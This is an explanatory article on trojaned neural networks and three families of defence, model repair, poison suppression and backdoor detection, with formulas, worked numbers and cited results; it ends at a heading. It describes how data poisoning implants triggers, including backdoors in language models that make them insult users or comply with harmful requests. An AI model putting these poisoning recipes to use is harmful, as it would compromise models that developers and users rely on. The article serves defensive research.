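# Defending against trojaned neural networks: model repair, poison suppression and backdoor detection

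## Trojaned networks and the three families of defence

A trojaned neural network behaves normally on ordinary inputs but does what an attacker chose when an input contains a secret signal, called the trigger. The trigger can be a small patch in the corner of an image, a pair of glasses on a face or a particular phrase in a sentence. The hidden behaviour is called a backdoor or a trojan, terms this literature uses interchangeably. The target is the output the attacker wants, which is usually one fixed label for an image classifier and can be a whole passage of text for a language model. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a traffic-sign classifier that reads a stop sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit sign, and a text generator that writes offensive completions after a trigger phrase.

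*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the first demonstration of a trojan attack in deep learning, focusing on outsourced training. Training a large network can take weeks on many processors, so many users hand the work to a cloud service or start from a model that somebody else has trained. An attacker who does the training can return a network that performs as well as the best on every sample the user has, but badly on inputs the attacker chooses.

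Defenders have three broad options. They can change the weights of a finished model so that its backdoor stops working (model repair). They can train on suspect data in a way that keeps the backdoor from forming (poison suppression). Or they can identify a bad model or input and refuse it (backdoor detection). Which options a defender can use depends mostly on how the backdoor got in and what the defender can see and change.

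### How a backdoor gets in

An attacker can tamper with a network's training data, its training code or its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 backdoor defences, lists all three routes.

Poisoned data is the route that researchers have studied most. The attacker takes some training examples, adds the trigger to each and returns them to the dataset. These are the poisoned examples, and their share of the whole is the poisoning rate: M altered examples in a set of N make a rate of M/N. For a patch on an image the alteration is simple arithmetic, which Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, write as

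x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

Here x is the original image, t is an image that holds the trigger pattern, m is a mask, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the image, and where it is 0, the image is unchanged. Values in between give a faint overlay that is harder to notice.

The victim then trains in the usual way, adjusting the weights θ to minimise

Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + Σ L(f(x′ⱼ; θ), yₜ)

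L is the loss, which measures how far the network's answer is from the label. The first sum runs over the clean examples with their own labels yᵢ, and the second over the poisoned examples with the target label yₜ. An ordinary training program treats both kinds of example alike, and a modern network has the capacity to fit both. The trigger is also the easier thing to learn. Goldblum and colleagues point out that only the trigger in a mislabelled image is related to the label, so training pushes the network to rely on it.

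This recipe gives each poisoned example a false label, which makes it a dirty-label attack. A person who looks through the data may notice a picture of a cat labelled "truck". In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. This is harder, because the network can learn such an image from its ordinary content and ignore the trigger. The attack in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) therefore distorts the chosen images to make their ordinary content difficult to learn from, then adds the trigger. It was tested on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. With only 75 poisoned images, one version of the attack passed 50% ASR for half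 of the classes, and the attacks had no visible effect on ordinary test accuracy.

Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones. But in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) regards clean-label attacks as the more realistic threat, because in many settings the attacker can supply data but cannot control the labels. In malware classification, for example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus software then assigns the label.

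An attacker who can edit the training code does not need to change the stored data. NIST lists the random number generator and third-party libraries, which are often open source, as places where an attacker could make such an edit. One known attack changes how the loss is computed, so there are no poisoned images to find in the dataset.

The third route starts from a trained model. In one attack that Goldblum and colleagues describe, the attacker picks a region of the input and some neurons that respond strongly to it, generates artificial training images from the model, stamps the trigger on them and retrains a few layers, without needing the original training data. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks in which a tampered pre-trained network passes its backdoor on to classifiers built on top of it. It also covers attacks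 on the memory of the machine that runs the model, one of which implants a backdoor by flipping a single bit.

*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, describes three everyday situations that differ in what the attacker can alter and what the defender can still do. When a user downloads a dataset, the attacker could have altered only the data, and the user controls everything else. When a user sends data to an outside training service, the attacker could alter both the data and the training run, but the user still gets back a model to examine and change. When a user adopts a finished model, the attacker controlled everything up to delivery. The user can still modify that model if the supplier hands over its files, but not if the supplier offers only a programming interface (API). Defences that work in the third situation also work in the first two, but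 the reverse is often not true.

### A worked example

Suppose an attacker wants a CIFAR-10 classifier to label any image "truck" on command. The attacker takes 500 of the 50,000 training images, all from the other nine classes, stamps a 3 × 3 white square in one corner of each and changes their labels to "truck". The poisoning rate is 1%, but one in eleven of the 5,500 images now labelled "truck" is a stamped image from another class.

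The user trains a network and measures its clean accuracy, the share of inputs without a trigger that it classifies correctly. It gets 9,400 of the 10,000 test images right, or 94%, about what the same network would score after training on clean data. The attacker tests only the 9,000 images that show something other than a truck, because real trucks would count as successes with or without a backdoor. With the white square added, the network classifies 8,910 of these images as trucks, an ASR of 99%.

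Measured results are similar to these round numbers. In *Prompting the Unseen* (2024), a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, reached 93.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after clean training. After the BadNets patch attack it reached 93.6%, with an ASR of 100%. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) reports 94.36% accuracy and 100% ASR for the same attack on the same kind of network. *Prompting the Unseen* also tested six other attacks. Across all seven, clean accuracy ranged from 92.6% to 94.1% and ASR never fell below 98.7%. The most accurate trojaned network scored higher than the clean one, so no cut-off on test accuracy could have separated the clean model from the trojaned ones.

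A test score is an average over the test set, and none of the test images carries the trigger. Even if ten of the 10,000 images had carried it by accident, they could have lowered the score by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the sampling error of about 0.25 points.

Li and colleagues give a more formal version of the same point. They describe the attacker's problem as minimising a weighted sum of three risks:

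Rₛ + λ₁ · R_b + λ₂ · Rₚ

The standard risk Rₛ is the chance that the model gets an ordinary input wrong. The backdoor risk R_b is the chance that a triggered input fails to produce the target, and the perceivable risk Rₚ is the chance that a person or a program notices the poisoned examples. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the attacker cares about R_b and Rₚ. A test on held-out data estimates only Rₛ, which the attacker, like an honest developer, has already tried to keep low.

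NIST notes that when an attacker poisons data only to make a model perform worse, the damage usually shows up in standard test measures such as accuracy and precision. A backdoor is designed to leave those measures intact.

The user also cannot expect to find the trigger by trying random patches. A 3 × 3 patch in a known corner has nine pixels, each with three colour values from 0 to 255, which gives 256²⁷ possible patches, or about 10⁶⁵. Other sizes, other positions and triggers that are not patches add to that number. In practice the search is much easier, because trojaned networks often respond to patterns that only resemble the original trigger. This helps trigger inversion, the search for an input pattern that makes a suspect model behave as if triggered. Trigger inversion still needs a way to guide the search, and the best methods depend on access that many users lack.

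### What the defender can see and change

White-box access means that the defender can read the model's weights, and can change them if they have their own copy of the model. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model has this kind of access. Black-box access means that the defender can only send inputs and read outputs, as customers of a commercial model service do. Some of these services return a probability for every class, but others return only the predicted label, which rules out defences that rely on the probabilities. Grey-box access covers anything in between, such as a service that exposes some of a model's internal features but not its weights.

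Papers define white-box and grey-box access differently. Abad and colleagues reserve "white-box" for a defender who knows the weights, the training data and the training procedure, so a defender with only the weights has grey-box access. Guo and colleagues count a defence as white-box if it needs the model's files. The looser definition is more useful for sorting defences, because repair methods generally need the weights but seldom the original training data.

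A defender may also be allowed to read a model's weights but not change them. An outside auditor in this position can use the full range of white-box tools to look for a backdoor but cannot remove one.

Two further resources determine what a defender can do. One is the training data together with control of the training run, which a developer has but a later user of the model normally does not. The other is trusted clean data, a small set of examples that the defender knows to be free of poison. Abad and colleagues describe a clean held-out set as a standard assumption in the literature, but Abbasi and colleagues list limited access to such a set, along with computing budgets, among the practical constraints on defenders. A defender who suspects their data supplier may have no other source of examples.

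Attackers also differ in what they know. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the backdoor to evade it. This matters for nearly every result on backdoor defence, since most methods rely on some regularity in the attacks that existed at the time. Li and colleagues judged that later adaptive attacks had bypassed almost all defences without a mathematical guarantee.

### Where each family acts

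*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) defines model repair as modifying an already trained model, without needing to control the original training. The defender might briefly retrain the network on clean data, or delete neurons that seem to serve the backdoor. A cautious user can repair every downloaded model without first checking it for a backdoor, at the risk of damaging a clean one.

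Poison suppression changes the training procedure so that poisoned examples do not implant a backdoor. The defender has a dataset that may contain poison but does not know which examples are bad. The defender can, for example, add noise to the updates or alter the images heavily during training so that the trigger rarely appears intact. The result is again a model, but ideally one that never had a backdoor.

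Backdoor detection looks for backdoors or their triggers without changing the model. Model-level detection decides whether a model has a backdoor, and a user would naturally not deploy one that does. Input-level detection decides whether a particular input carries a trigger, so that the input can be blocked while the model keeps serving everyone else. Guo and colleagues compare input-level detection to a firewall. A model-level check happens once and can take hours, whereas an input-level check has to keep pace with traffic. Input-level detection can be useful even when the user already knows that the model has a backdoor but has no alternative to it.

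The table sets out what each family typically requires. Individual methods depart from it.

| Family | Reads the weights? | Changes the weights? | Needs the training data? | Controls training? | Needs trusted clean data? | Hands back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model repair | Yes | Yes | No | No | Usually, a small set | A model |
| Poison suppression | Yes, as the trainer | Yes, as the trainer | Yes, poison included | Yes | Often not | A model |
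| Detection, model-level | Some methods; others only send queries | No | Usually not | No | Often, a small set | A verdict on the model |
| Detection, input-level | Some methods; others only send queries | No | Usually not | No | Some methods, a small set | A verdict on each input |

The entries for repair and suppression follow the pattern in *BackdoorBox* (Li, Ya and colleagues, 2023), a software toolbox that lists the requirements of each method it implements. All four of its repair methods need white-box access and local clean samples, and all three of its suppression methods need training from scratch. There are exceptions, such as a pruning method in the image, text and audio benchmark *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) that needs only the suspect model and no clean data. Requirements vary most among detection methods. Some need access to the weights to compute gradients,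 while others need only predicted labels.

The last column also determines how researchers score a defence. For repair and suppression, they report the resulting model's clean accuracy, which should stay high, and its ASR, which should fall towards zero. A detector sorts models or inputs into good and bad, so Li and colleagues recommend the usual classifier measures of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of bad cases that raise an alarm). These two sets of figures are not directly comparable. A detector with 95% recall leaves the backdoor in place and its users have to deal with every false alarm, while a model repaired to an ASR of 5% may have lost accuracy for everyone.

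### Where the division comes from

Guo and colleagues list model repairing, poison suppression and backdoor detection as examples of existing defences, and say that most of them assume white-box access. These terms are somewhat older. "Poison suppression" is one of seven types of defence without guarantees in the survey by Li and colleagues, which groups them by analogy with a lock and key. A backdoor attack needs a backdoor in the model, a trigger in the input and a match between the two, so a defender can remove the backdoor, remove the trigger or prevent the match. The *BackdoorBox* toolbox, by Li and colleagues, divides defences into six types: input pre-processing, model repairing, poison suppression, model diagnosis, sample diagnosis and certified defences. Yiming Li is an author of all three works, which helps explain the shared terms.

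Goldblum and colleagues also divide defences into three groups, which closely match the three families here: those that detect poisoning, those that repair a poisoned model and those that train robustly in the first place. However, they also cover data poisoning without triggers, and they class the screening of training data as detection.

Abad and colleagues classify defences by whether they operate before, during or after training. By their count, nearly 60% of published defences operate after training and 33% during it. This scheme separates poison suppression cleanly from the rest but groups repair with model-level detection, although repair changes the model and detection does not. They distinguish the two with a second label for the task a defence performs. They also criticise the field's emphasis on defences applied after training, arguing that a defender who waits until then has missed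 more effective opportunities to intervene.

Certified defences come with a proof that no attack below a stated size can change the model's answer. *BackdoorBox* and the NIST scheme put them in a category of their own, but certification describes how strong the assurance is, not where the defence acts. For example, a certified method that trains many models on separate slices of the data and combines their votes controls training, so it belongs with poison suppression.

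Several other methods fit more than one family. Neural Cleanse, an early and influential defence, reconstructs a likely trigger from the weights, uses it to judge whether the model has a backdoor, and can then use it to remove the backdoor. Goldblum and colleagues therefore discuss the method under both detection and repair. An auditor who may read the weights but not change them can use Neural Cleanse only for detection.

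Anti-Backdoor Learning mixes the families in another way. *BackdoorBench* (2024) describes it as picking out likely poisoned examples by how quickly the network fits them early in training, then training the network to unlearn them. The first step resembles detection and the second resembles repair. Yu and colleagues still class the method as poison suppression, which fits the access it needs, since only someone who holds the data and runs the training can use it. A defence based on self-training is harder to place. *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning* (2023) uses altered images to weaken the poison during training, then trains again to erase what remains, and the paper puts this method in both categories.

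A defender can also filter the training set by looking for poisoned examples before or between training runs, removing them and training on the rest. Filtering is a form of detection, but it identifies poisoned training examples, and its purpose is to keep a backdoor from forming. It requires the training data, which most users of a finished model never see, so in practice it is available to the same people who can use poison suppression.

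Input cleaning alters every input before it reaches the model, for example by shrinking and padding an image or passing it through a second network that redraws it, in the hope that any trigger will no longer match the backdoor. Li and colleagues cite evidence that slightly changing the position or appearance of a fixed trigger can make an attack much less reliable. Input cleaning fits none of the three families because it leaves the weights unchanged, involves no training and doesn't determine whether an input contains a trigger. It requires so little access that even an API customer can try it.

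## Poison suppression: training on data that may be poisoned

Many poison-suppression methods rely on the observation that a network often learns a trigger faster than the real task. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) measured this for nine attacks on CIFAR-10, poisoning 10% of the training images in each case. The average loss on poisoned examples always fell much faster than the loss on clean ones. For six of the nine attacks, the poisoned-example loss was close to zero after two passes through the data (epochs).

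A network needs many epochs to fit the harder clean images, but it learns a trigger quickly because the trigger is a single easy clue. An attacker could choose a trigger that is harder to learn, but would then need more poisoned examples or have a lower attack success rate.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) uses this difference in speed to choose which examples the network will unlearn. Choosing by lowest loss alone is unreliable, because many clean images also reach a low loss as training goes on. Li and colleagues trained normally for 20 epochs on data with 10% BadNets poison, then took the 1% of images with the lowest loss. Only 26% of those images were poisoned on CIFAR-10, and 21% on a subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

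ABL therefore changes the loss function for the first 20 of its 100 epochs. The network minimises the average, over all training examples, of

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss on one example and γ is a threshold, set to 0.5. The sign is +1 when the loss is above the threshold and −1 when it is below, so training lowers high losses as usual but pushes low ones back up. The losses of clean examples stay near the threshold, while those of poisoned examples fall below it. With this change, the isolated 1% contained only poisoned images on CIFAR-10, the ImageNet subset and a set of German traffic signs.

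The network then trains normally on the full dataset for 60 epochs to recover its accuracy. In the last 20 epochs, at a very low learning rate, it minimises

(average ℓ over the remaining examples) − (average ℓ over the isolated examples)

The minus sign means that training now raises the loss on the isolated examples, which weakens the link between trigger and target.

Suppose three of a dataset's ten images carry a white square and the false label "truck", and the defender isolates two images. After the first stage, the poisoned images have losses of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30, and the clean ones range from 0.44 to 1.40. The training step pushes the loss of the clean image at 0.44 up towards 0.5, but it pushes up the loss of the poisoned image at 0.02 only weakly. A loss of ℓ means that the network gives the label a probability of e^−ℓ, and the push on that label's score is proportional to 1 −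 e^−ℓ. This is 0.36 for the clean image and 0.02 for the poisoned one, which helps explain why examples whose loss falls quickly to near zero tend to stay there. The defender isolates the two images with the lowest losses, 0.02 and 0.04, both of which are poisoned.

Suppose that after the recovery stage the two isolated images have a loss of 0.01 each and the other eight have 0.10 each. The objective is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. Unlearning then raises the loss on the isolated images to 3.0, so the probability of "truck" falls from 99% to 5%. The third poisoned image has the same trigger, so its loss also rises to 3.0. The average over the other eight becomes (7 × 0.10 + 3.0) / 8 = 0.46, and the objective becomes 0.46 − 3.0 = −2.54. The first term is slightly worse, but the second is much better.

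By the same arithmetic, a small isolated set can outweigh a larger amount of poison left behind. If CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 poisoned images and the defender isolates 500 of them, the other 4,500 make up only 9% of the first average, while the isolated ones make up all of the second. Deleting the isolated images and retraining loses this advantage. When Li and colleagues tried it, the remaining poison kept ASR at 100%, whereas ABL reduced it to 3%.

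If the defender had isolated one poisoned image and one clean photograph of a frog, each would have had half the weight in the second average. Training would work against the trigger half as strongly, and it would also teach the network not to classify the frog as a frog. Other frog photographs in the first average would counteract this, but an image in an isolated set of 500 has 99 times the weight of one among the remaining 49,500. Li and colleagues isolated between 1% and 20% of the data and found, as expected, that larger sets lowered ASR further but also reduced clean accuracy. A few mistakes are tolerable at the default 1%. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on entirely clean CIFAR-10 data, where every isolated image was a mistake.

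Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL reduced average ASR from 97.7% to 7.7%. Average clean accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.8%, but this comparison favours ABL, which used random cropping, flipping and similar alterations for 60 epochs while the undefended networks used none. With half of the data poisoned, ABL still kept ASR between 5% and 27% for the four attacks tested. At 70%, it still stopped BadNets, but ASR stayed above 60% for two other attacks.

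### Learning features without labels

Decoupling-based backdoor defense (DBD) prevents the network from linking the trigger to the target label while it is learning what to look for in an image. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) examined the network's features, which are its internal descriptions of images. Poisoned images formed their own cluster after ordinary training, but lay close to clean images of the same real object after training without labels.

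DBD divides the network into a feature extractor with weights w_c and a final classifier with weights w_f, and trains in three stages:

1. Choose w_c to minimise Σ L₁(x; w_c), using the images x without their labels.
2. Freeze w_c and choose w_f to minimise Σ L₂(f(x; w_c, w_f), y), using all images and their labels y.
3. Keep the labels of the half of the images with the lowest loss, discard the other labels and fine-tune the whole network by minimising L₃.

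For L₁, Huang and colleagues use SimCLR, which makes two heavily altered copies of each image and trains the network to give both copies similar features. The alterations often damage the trigger, and this stage uses no labels, so the network has no target label to connect the trigger to. In the second stage, a stamped frog labelled "truck" still has the features of a frog, so the classifier has trouble fitting the label and the loss stays high. DBD therefore treats images with a high loss as suspicious, whereas ABL looks for those with a low loss. L₃ is a semi-supervised loss, which trains the network on labelled and unlabelled images together.

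Against four attacks on CIFAR-10, DBD reduced ASR from at least 98% to below 2%, but lowered clean accuracy by about 2 to 5 points. The first stage was essential, since ASR stayed above 98% when Huang and colleagues replaced it with ordinary labelled training. The third stage mainly restores accuracy, which was only about 82% after the first two.

Another team got similar results in *Training with More Confidence* (2022), where DBD kept ASR below 2% against six attacks and lost 2.3 to 3.7 points of accuracy. Huang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, optimising a trigger as large as the image so that poisoned images would still cluster after training without labels. The attack reached 99.7% ASR on an undefended network but 1.0% against DBD, probably because the attacker optimised the trigger on a different trained network from the defender's.

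### Limiting the influence of each example

Differentially private training was designed to stop a model from revealing too much about any one training example. The same limit on influence could in principle stop a poisoned example from teaching a backdoor. Ordinary training averages the gradients gᵢ, the directions in which each example would move the weights. The standard private method, DP-SGD, replaces that average over a batch of B examples with

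(1/B) · [ Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + noise ]

where the noise is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC. Clipping shrinks any gradient longer than C to length C. If C is 1, a gradient of length 20 shrinks to 1 and one of length 0.5 does not change. This matters for dirty-label poison, since a false label that the network does not expect tends to produce a large gradient. The noise then hides much of what remains of any one example's effect.

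Backdoor attacks are hard to suppress with private training because they use many examples that push in the same direction. Five hundred clipped gradients still add up, and the privacy guarantee weakens quickly as the number of coordinated examples grows. Adding enough noise to hide them also hides much of the real task. Huang and colleagues tuned DP-SGD separately for each of three dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy was still only 44% to 53%, compared with about 94% without a defence, and ASR remained between 15% and 40%. These results come from a paper proposing a competing defence, but the accuracy gap is too large to make private training attractive on this evidence.

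### Planting a defensive backdoor

Some defenders accept that the network will learn the attacker's trigger, and teach it a second trigger that overrides the first. Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue, in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (2023), first isolate a small set of suspects, for example with the first stage of ABL. They estimate a new label r(x) for each suspect and, where it differs from the given label y, add a small black square called a stamp. Writing S(x) for the stamped image, the altered examples are

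{ (S(x), r(x)) : x is a suspect and r(x) ≠ y }

The defender puts these back into the dataset, trains normally, and then stamps every input once the model is in use. The network learns not to assign the target label to images that carry both the attacker's trigger and the stamp. The stamp has little effect on clean images.

Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, this method had an average ASR of 0.5% and clean accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 2.7% and 90.0% for ABL in the same tests. But it leaves the attacker's backdoor in the weights, so anyone who runs the model without the stamp gets a trojaned network. The defender can use this to detect triggered inputs, by running each input with and without the stamp and rejecting it if the answers differ. With this check, the system either rejected or correctly classified more than 99% of triggered images.

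PDB (2024), short for proactive defensive backdoor, works without searching for suspicious examples. *P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as adding a defensive trigger to reserved examples and changing their labels by a reversible rule. For instance, if the rule adds one to every label number, then after training the defender adds the trigger to each input and subtracts one from the network's answer. The attacker's trigger may still be present in the input, but the defensive trigger makes the network answer with the changed labels. The rule requires a fixed list of labels, so PDB does not work for models that write text.

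### Language models

P2P, short for poison-to-poison, extends this idea to text. Zhao and colleagues copy 20% to 30% of the fine-tuning examples, add a harmless prompt to each copy and change its label. With n original labels, label i becomes i + n, so a sentiment task with labels 0 and 1 gains labels 2 and 3. For tasks with free-form answers, the new answer is the old one with a fixed prefix. They then fine-tune the model on the original and altered examples together. After training, the defender adds the prompt to every input and converts the new labels back to the original ones.

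The altered copies come from the same suspect dataset. If 2% of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 2,500 will contain about 50 of them, and P2P will train the model on a translated version of the attacker's label for each one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the reserved examples may be a security risk, but the attack success rate stayed below about 10% on sentiment analysis of film reviews as they increased the poisoning rate.

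Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, protect instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a language model to follow requests. The defender replaces 4% of the training data with examples that contain one of four rare letter pairs, such as "mn" or "bb", each paired with a nonsense reply. The aim is for the model to represent the attacker's trigger and the defender's triggers in a similar way, so that removing the known ones also removes the unknown one. A second stage fine-tunes the model on 128 trusted clean examples with the loss

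CE(x, y) − λ · log σ( π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d) )

CE is the ordinary loss on instruction x and good answer y. The instruction x_d is x with a defensive trigger, y_d is the nonsense reply, π is the probability the model gives a reply, σ maps its input to the range 0 to 1, and λ is 0.1. The second term rewards the model for preferring the good answer when a trigger is present.

There is some evidence that the triggers do merge. Kim and Lee compared how the two kinds of trigger changed the model's internal state and found an average overlap of 0.25 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random directions overlapped by 0.001 or less. Fine-tuning on the 128 clean examples alone was much less effective, leaving ASR between 80% and 95% for three of the four triggers they used to make Llama2-7B insult its users.

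The method is sensitive to the number of defensive triggers. In tests on a smaller model, four defensive triggers kept the attack success rate (ASR) at or below 0.5% for all four attacks. With one defensive trigger, an attacker's trigger based on sentence structure still worked 99% of the time, and with six, ASR ranged from 39% to 97%. A defender cannot measure ASR without knowing the attacker's trigger, so would have no direct way to tell if they had chosen the wrong number.

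DeCE, short for deceptive cross-entropy, changes the loss function and leaves the data alone. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, designed it for models that write or repair code. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient is proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the next piece of code in the training example. If an attacker has inserted something that the model considers very unlikely, p is close to zero and the gradient can be enormous. DeCE replaces the model's prediction p and the label y with

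p′ = αᵉ · p + (1 − αᵉ) · y′  and  y′ = (1 − ε) · y + ε/V

where e is the number of epochs so far, α is slightly below 1, ε is a small smoothing constant and V is the size of the vocabulary. The loss is then −Σ y′ log p′, averaged over the output. Mixing the label into the prediction makes the model appear to be partly right already. Ignoring the smoothing, the gradient factor can never exceed αᵉ/(1 − αᵉ). If α is 0.9 and p is 0.001, the factor is 8.9 in epoch 1 and 0.54 in epoch 10, compared with 1,000 under ordinary cross-entropy.

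The table gives example results for each method, first for an undefended model and then for a defended one. The task score for Kim and Lee is the share of instructions followed. For P2P it is accuracy, and for DeCE it is BLEU, which measures overlap with reference code.

| Method | Model and task | ASR | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive poisoning (Kim and Lee) | Llama2-7B, insults after a rare word | 83.5% → 0.9% | 54.6% → 54.6% |
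| Defensive poisoning | Qwen3-8B, insults after a sentence structure | 87.6% → 0% | 83.5% → 78.0% |
| P2P (Zhao and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B, film reviews | 100% → 3.6% | 94.0% → 96.4% |
| P2P | Llama-3.1-8B, customer reviews | 100% → 19.7% | 93.0% → 92.5% |
| P2P | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 93.7% → 0.8% | 76.7% → 76.0% |
| DeCE (Yang and colleagues) | CodeT5, writing Python | 97.0% → 0% | 74.7 → 71.7 |
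| DeCE | CodeT5p, repairing Java | 97.8% → 0% | 69.3 → 70.9 |

An ASR of 3.6% on film reviews is about as low as one could expect, because a model with 96% accuracy misclassifies roughly that share of reviews without any trigger. The 19.7% on customer reviews is well above that level. Comparing against the trojaned model understates how much defensive poisoning reduces instruction-following. Qwen3-8B followed 90.4% of instructions after training on clean data, but only 77% to 81% after the defence against the insult backdoors.

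Yang and colleagues also found that code models learned triggers late in training, whereas ABL relies on models learning them early. The models' scores on clean code hardly changed during fine-tuning, while ASR stayed low at first and then rose sharply. One likely reason is that the models had already learned to write code, so they had little left to learn of the real task. The small number of poisoned examples may also have contributed. Their Python dataset had 1,600 examples, so a 5% poisoning rate meant 80 poisoned examples per epoch, compared with 5,000 in the ABL experiments. A defender who isolated low-loss examples early in such a run could easily miss the poisoned ones.

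### Clean-label poison and unusual triggers

ABL and DBD handle the standard clean-label attacks well, even though the poisoned examples have correct labels. ABL reduced two of these attacks to 0.1% ASR or less on CIFAR-10, although the network learned one of them, a pattern of faint stripes, more slowly than most triggers. DBD kept ASR on the same two attacks below 2% in the tests for *Training with More Confidence*. The defensive backdoor of Liu and colleagues stamps only the suspects whose estimated label differs from the given one, so it would miss every clean-label example if all its estimates were correct. Some were wrong in the paper's test, where ASR was 0.5%.

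Triggers that vary or blend into the picture have been harder to suppress. ABL left an ASR of 16% for a faint overlay, 18% for a trigger that changes from image to image and 30% for an attack that combines ordinary objects. Li and colleagues suspect that overlays are harder to isolate because they resemble patterns in clean photographs. The changing trigger also defeated DBD in tests by Liu and colleagues, because the poisoned images still clustered together after training without labels. Li and colleagues left open whether an adaptive attacker could keep the loss on poisoned examples high enough to escape ABL.

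### When the poison is a tiny share of the data

ABL and the defensive backdoor of Liu and colleagues both isolate a fixed share of the data, but the defender does not know how much of the data is poisoned. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when the isolated share differs from the poisoned share. The table shows the ASR of the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10.

| Share isolated | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
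|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 8.8% | 62.0% | 78.7% |
| 5% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The defensive backdoor is too weak if the defender isolates too little data, but isolating too much lowers clean accuracy. With 1% poison, clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 91.2% when the isolated share rose from 1% to 10%. ABL is less sensitive to isolating too little, because unlearning works from a small sample of the poison. With 1% of the data poisoned and 1% isolated, its ASR was between 0% and 13% for six attacks. At lower poisoning rates, most of the isolated set has to be clean. The clean-label attack described earlier used 75 poisoned images, so an isolated set of 500 would contain at least 425 clean ones.

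For language models the mismatch can be far larger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing ordinary text followed by a trigger and random gibberish. A successful backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger. One hundred documents were not enough. With 250, the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

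Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples required changed little when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

A method that isolates a fixed share of the data therefore gets worse as the dataset grows. The largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read), of which 420,000 were poisoned. Isolating 1% of the data would set aside 2.6 billion tokens. Even if these included every poisoned document, more than 99.98% of them would be clean text, which ABL would then train the model to unlearn. Isolating a fixed number of documents would be more sensible, but the defender would need a score precise enough to rank the 250 poisoned documents near the top of an enormous list.

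Low loss would not identify the poisoned documents in this attack. Random tokens are unpredictable, so even a model that has learned the backdoor perfectly has a loss of about 12 per token on the gibberish, given a vocabulary of around 200,000, which is far higher than the loss on ordinary text. A gibberish filter might catch these documents, but it would not help against a backdoor whose target output is fluent text.

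DBD also uses a fixed share, but its mistakes are less harmful, because a clean example put on the wrong side of the split loses only its label. P2P, defensive poisoning and DeCE do not isolate anything, so they avoid the problem in principle. But their published tests used much higher poisoning rates: 2% in most P2P tests, 20% for defensive poisoning and 1% to 5% in the DeCE results above. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poison, and they did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

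### Who can use poison suppression

Only someone who holds the training data and runs the training can use all of these methods. Li and colleagues have in mind companies, research institutes and government agencies that train their own models on outside data, as well as commercial training services. A customer who uploads data to a fine-tuning service could add P2P's altered examples to the upload and its prompt to later queries, but could not use ABL's training schedule or DeCE's loss function unless the service offered them. These customers face the same threat, as Souly and colleagues showed by implanting a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning interface.

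## Model repair: changing the weights of a finished model

A defender who receives a finished model cannot rerun its training, but may still be able to change its weights. The usual starting point is a suspect model f with weights θ and a few hundred or a few thousand trusted clean examples. The defender looks for new weights θ′ that make

Pr[ f(x ⊕ t; θ′) = yₜ ]

as small as possible, where x ⊕ t is an input with the trigger added, while keeping clean accuracy close to that of the original model. The trusted data gives an estimate of clean accuracy. But the defender usually knows neither the trigger t nor the target yₜ, and so cannot compute this probability. Each repair method therefore works on a substitute for it, based on a guess about how a backdoor differs from the rest of the network. If the guess is wrong for a particular backdoor, the repair fails, and the defender may not notice.

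These methods require a copy of the weights and permission to change it, so API customers and auditors with read-only access cannot use them.

### Fine-tuning and pruning

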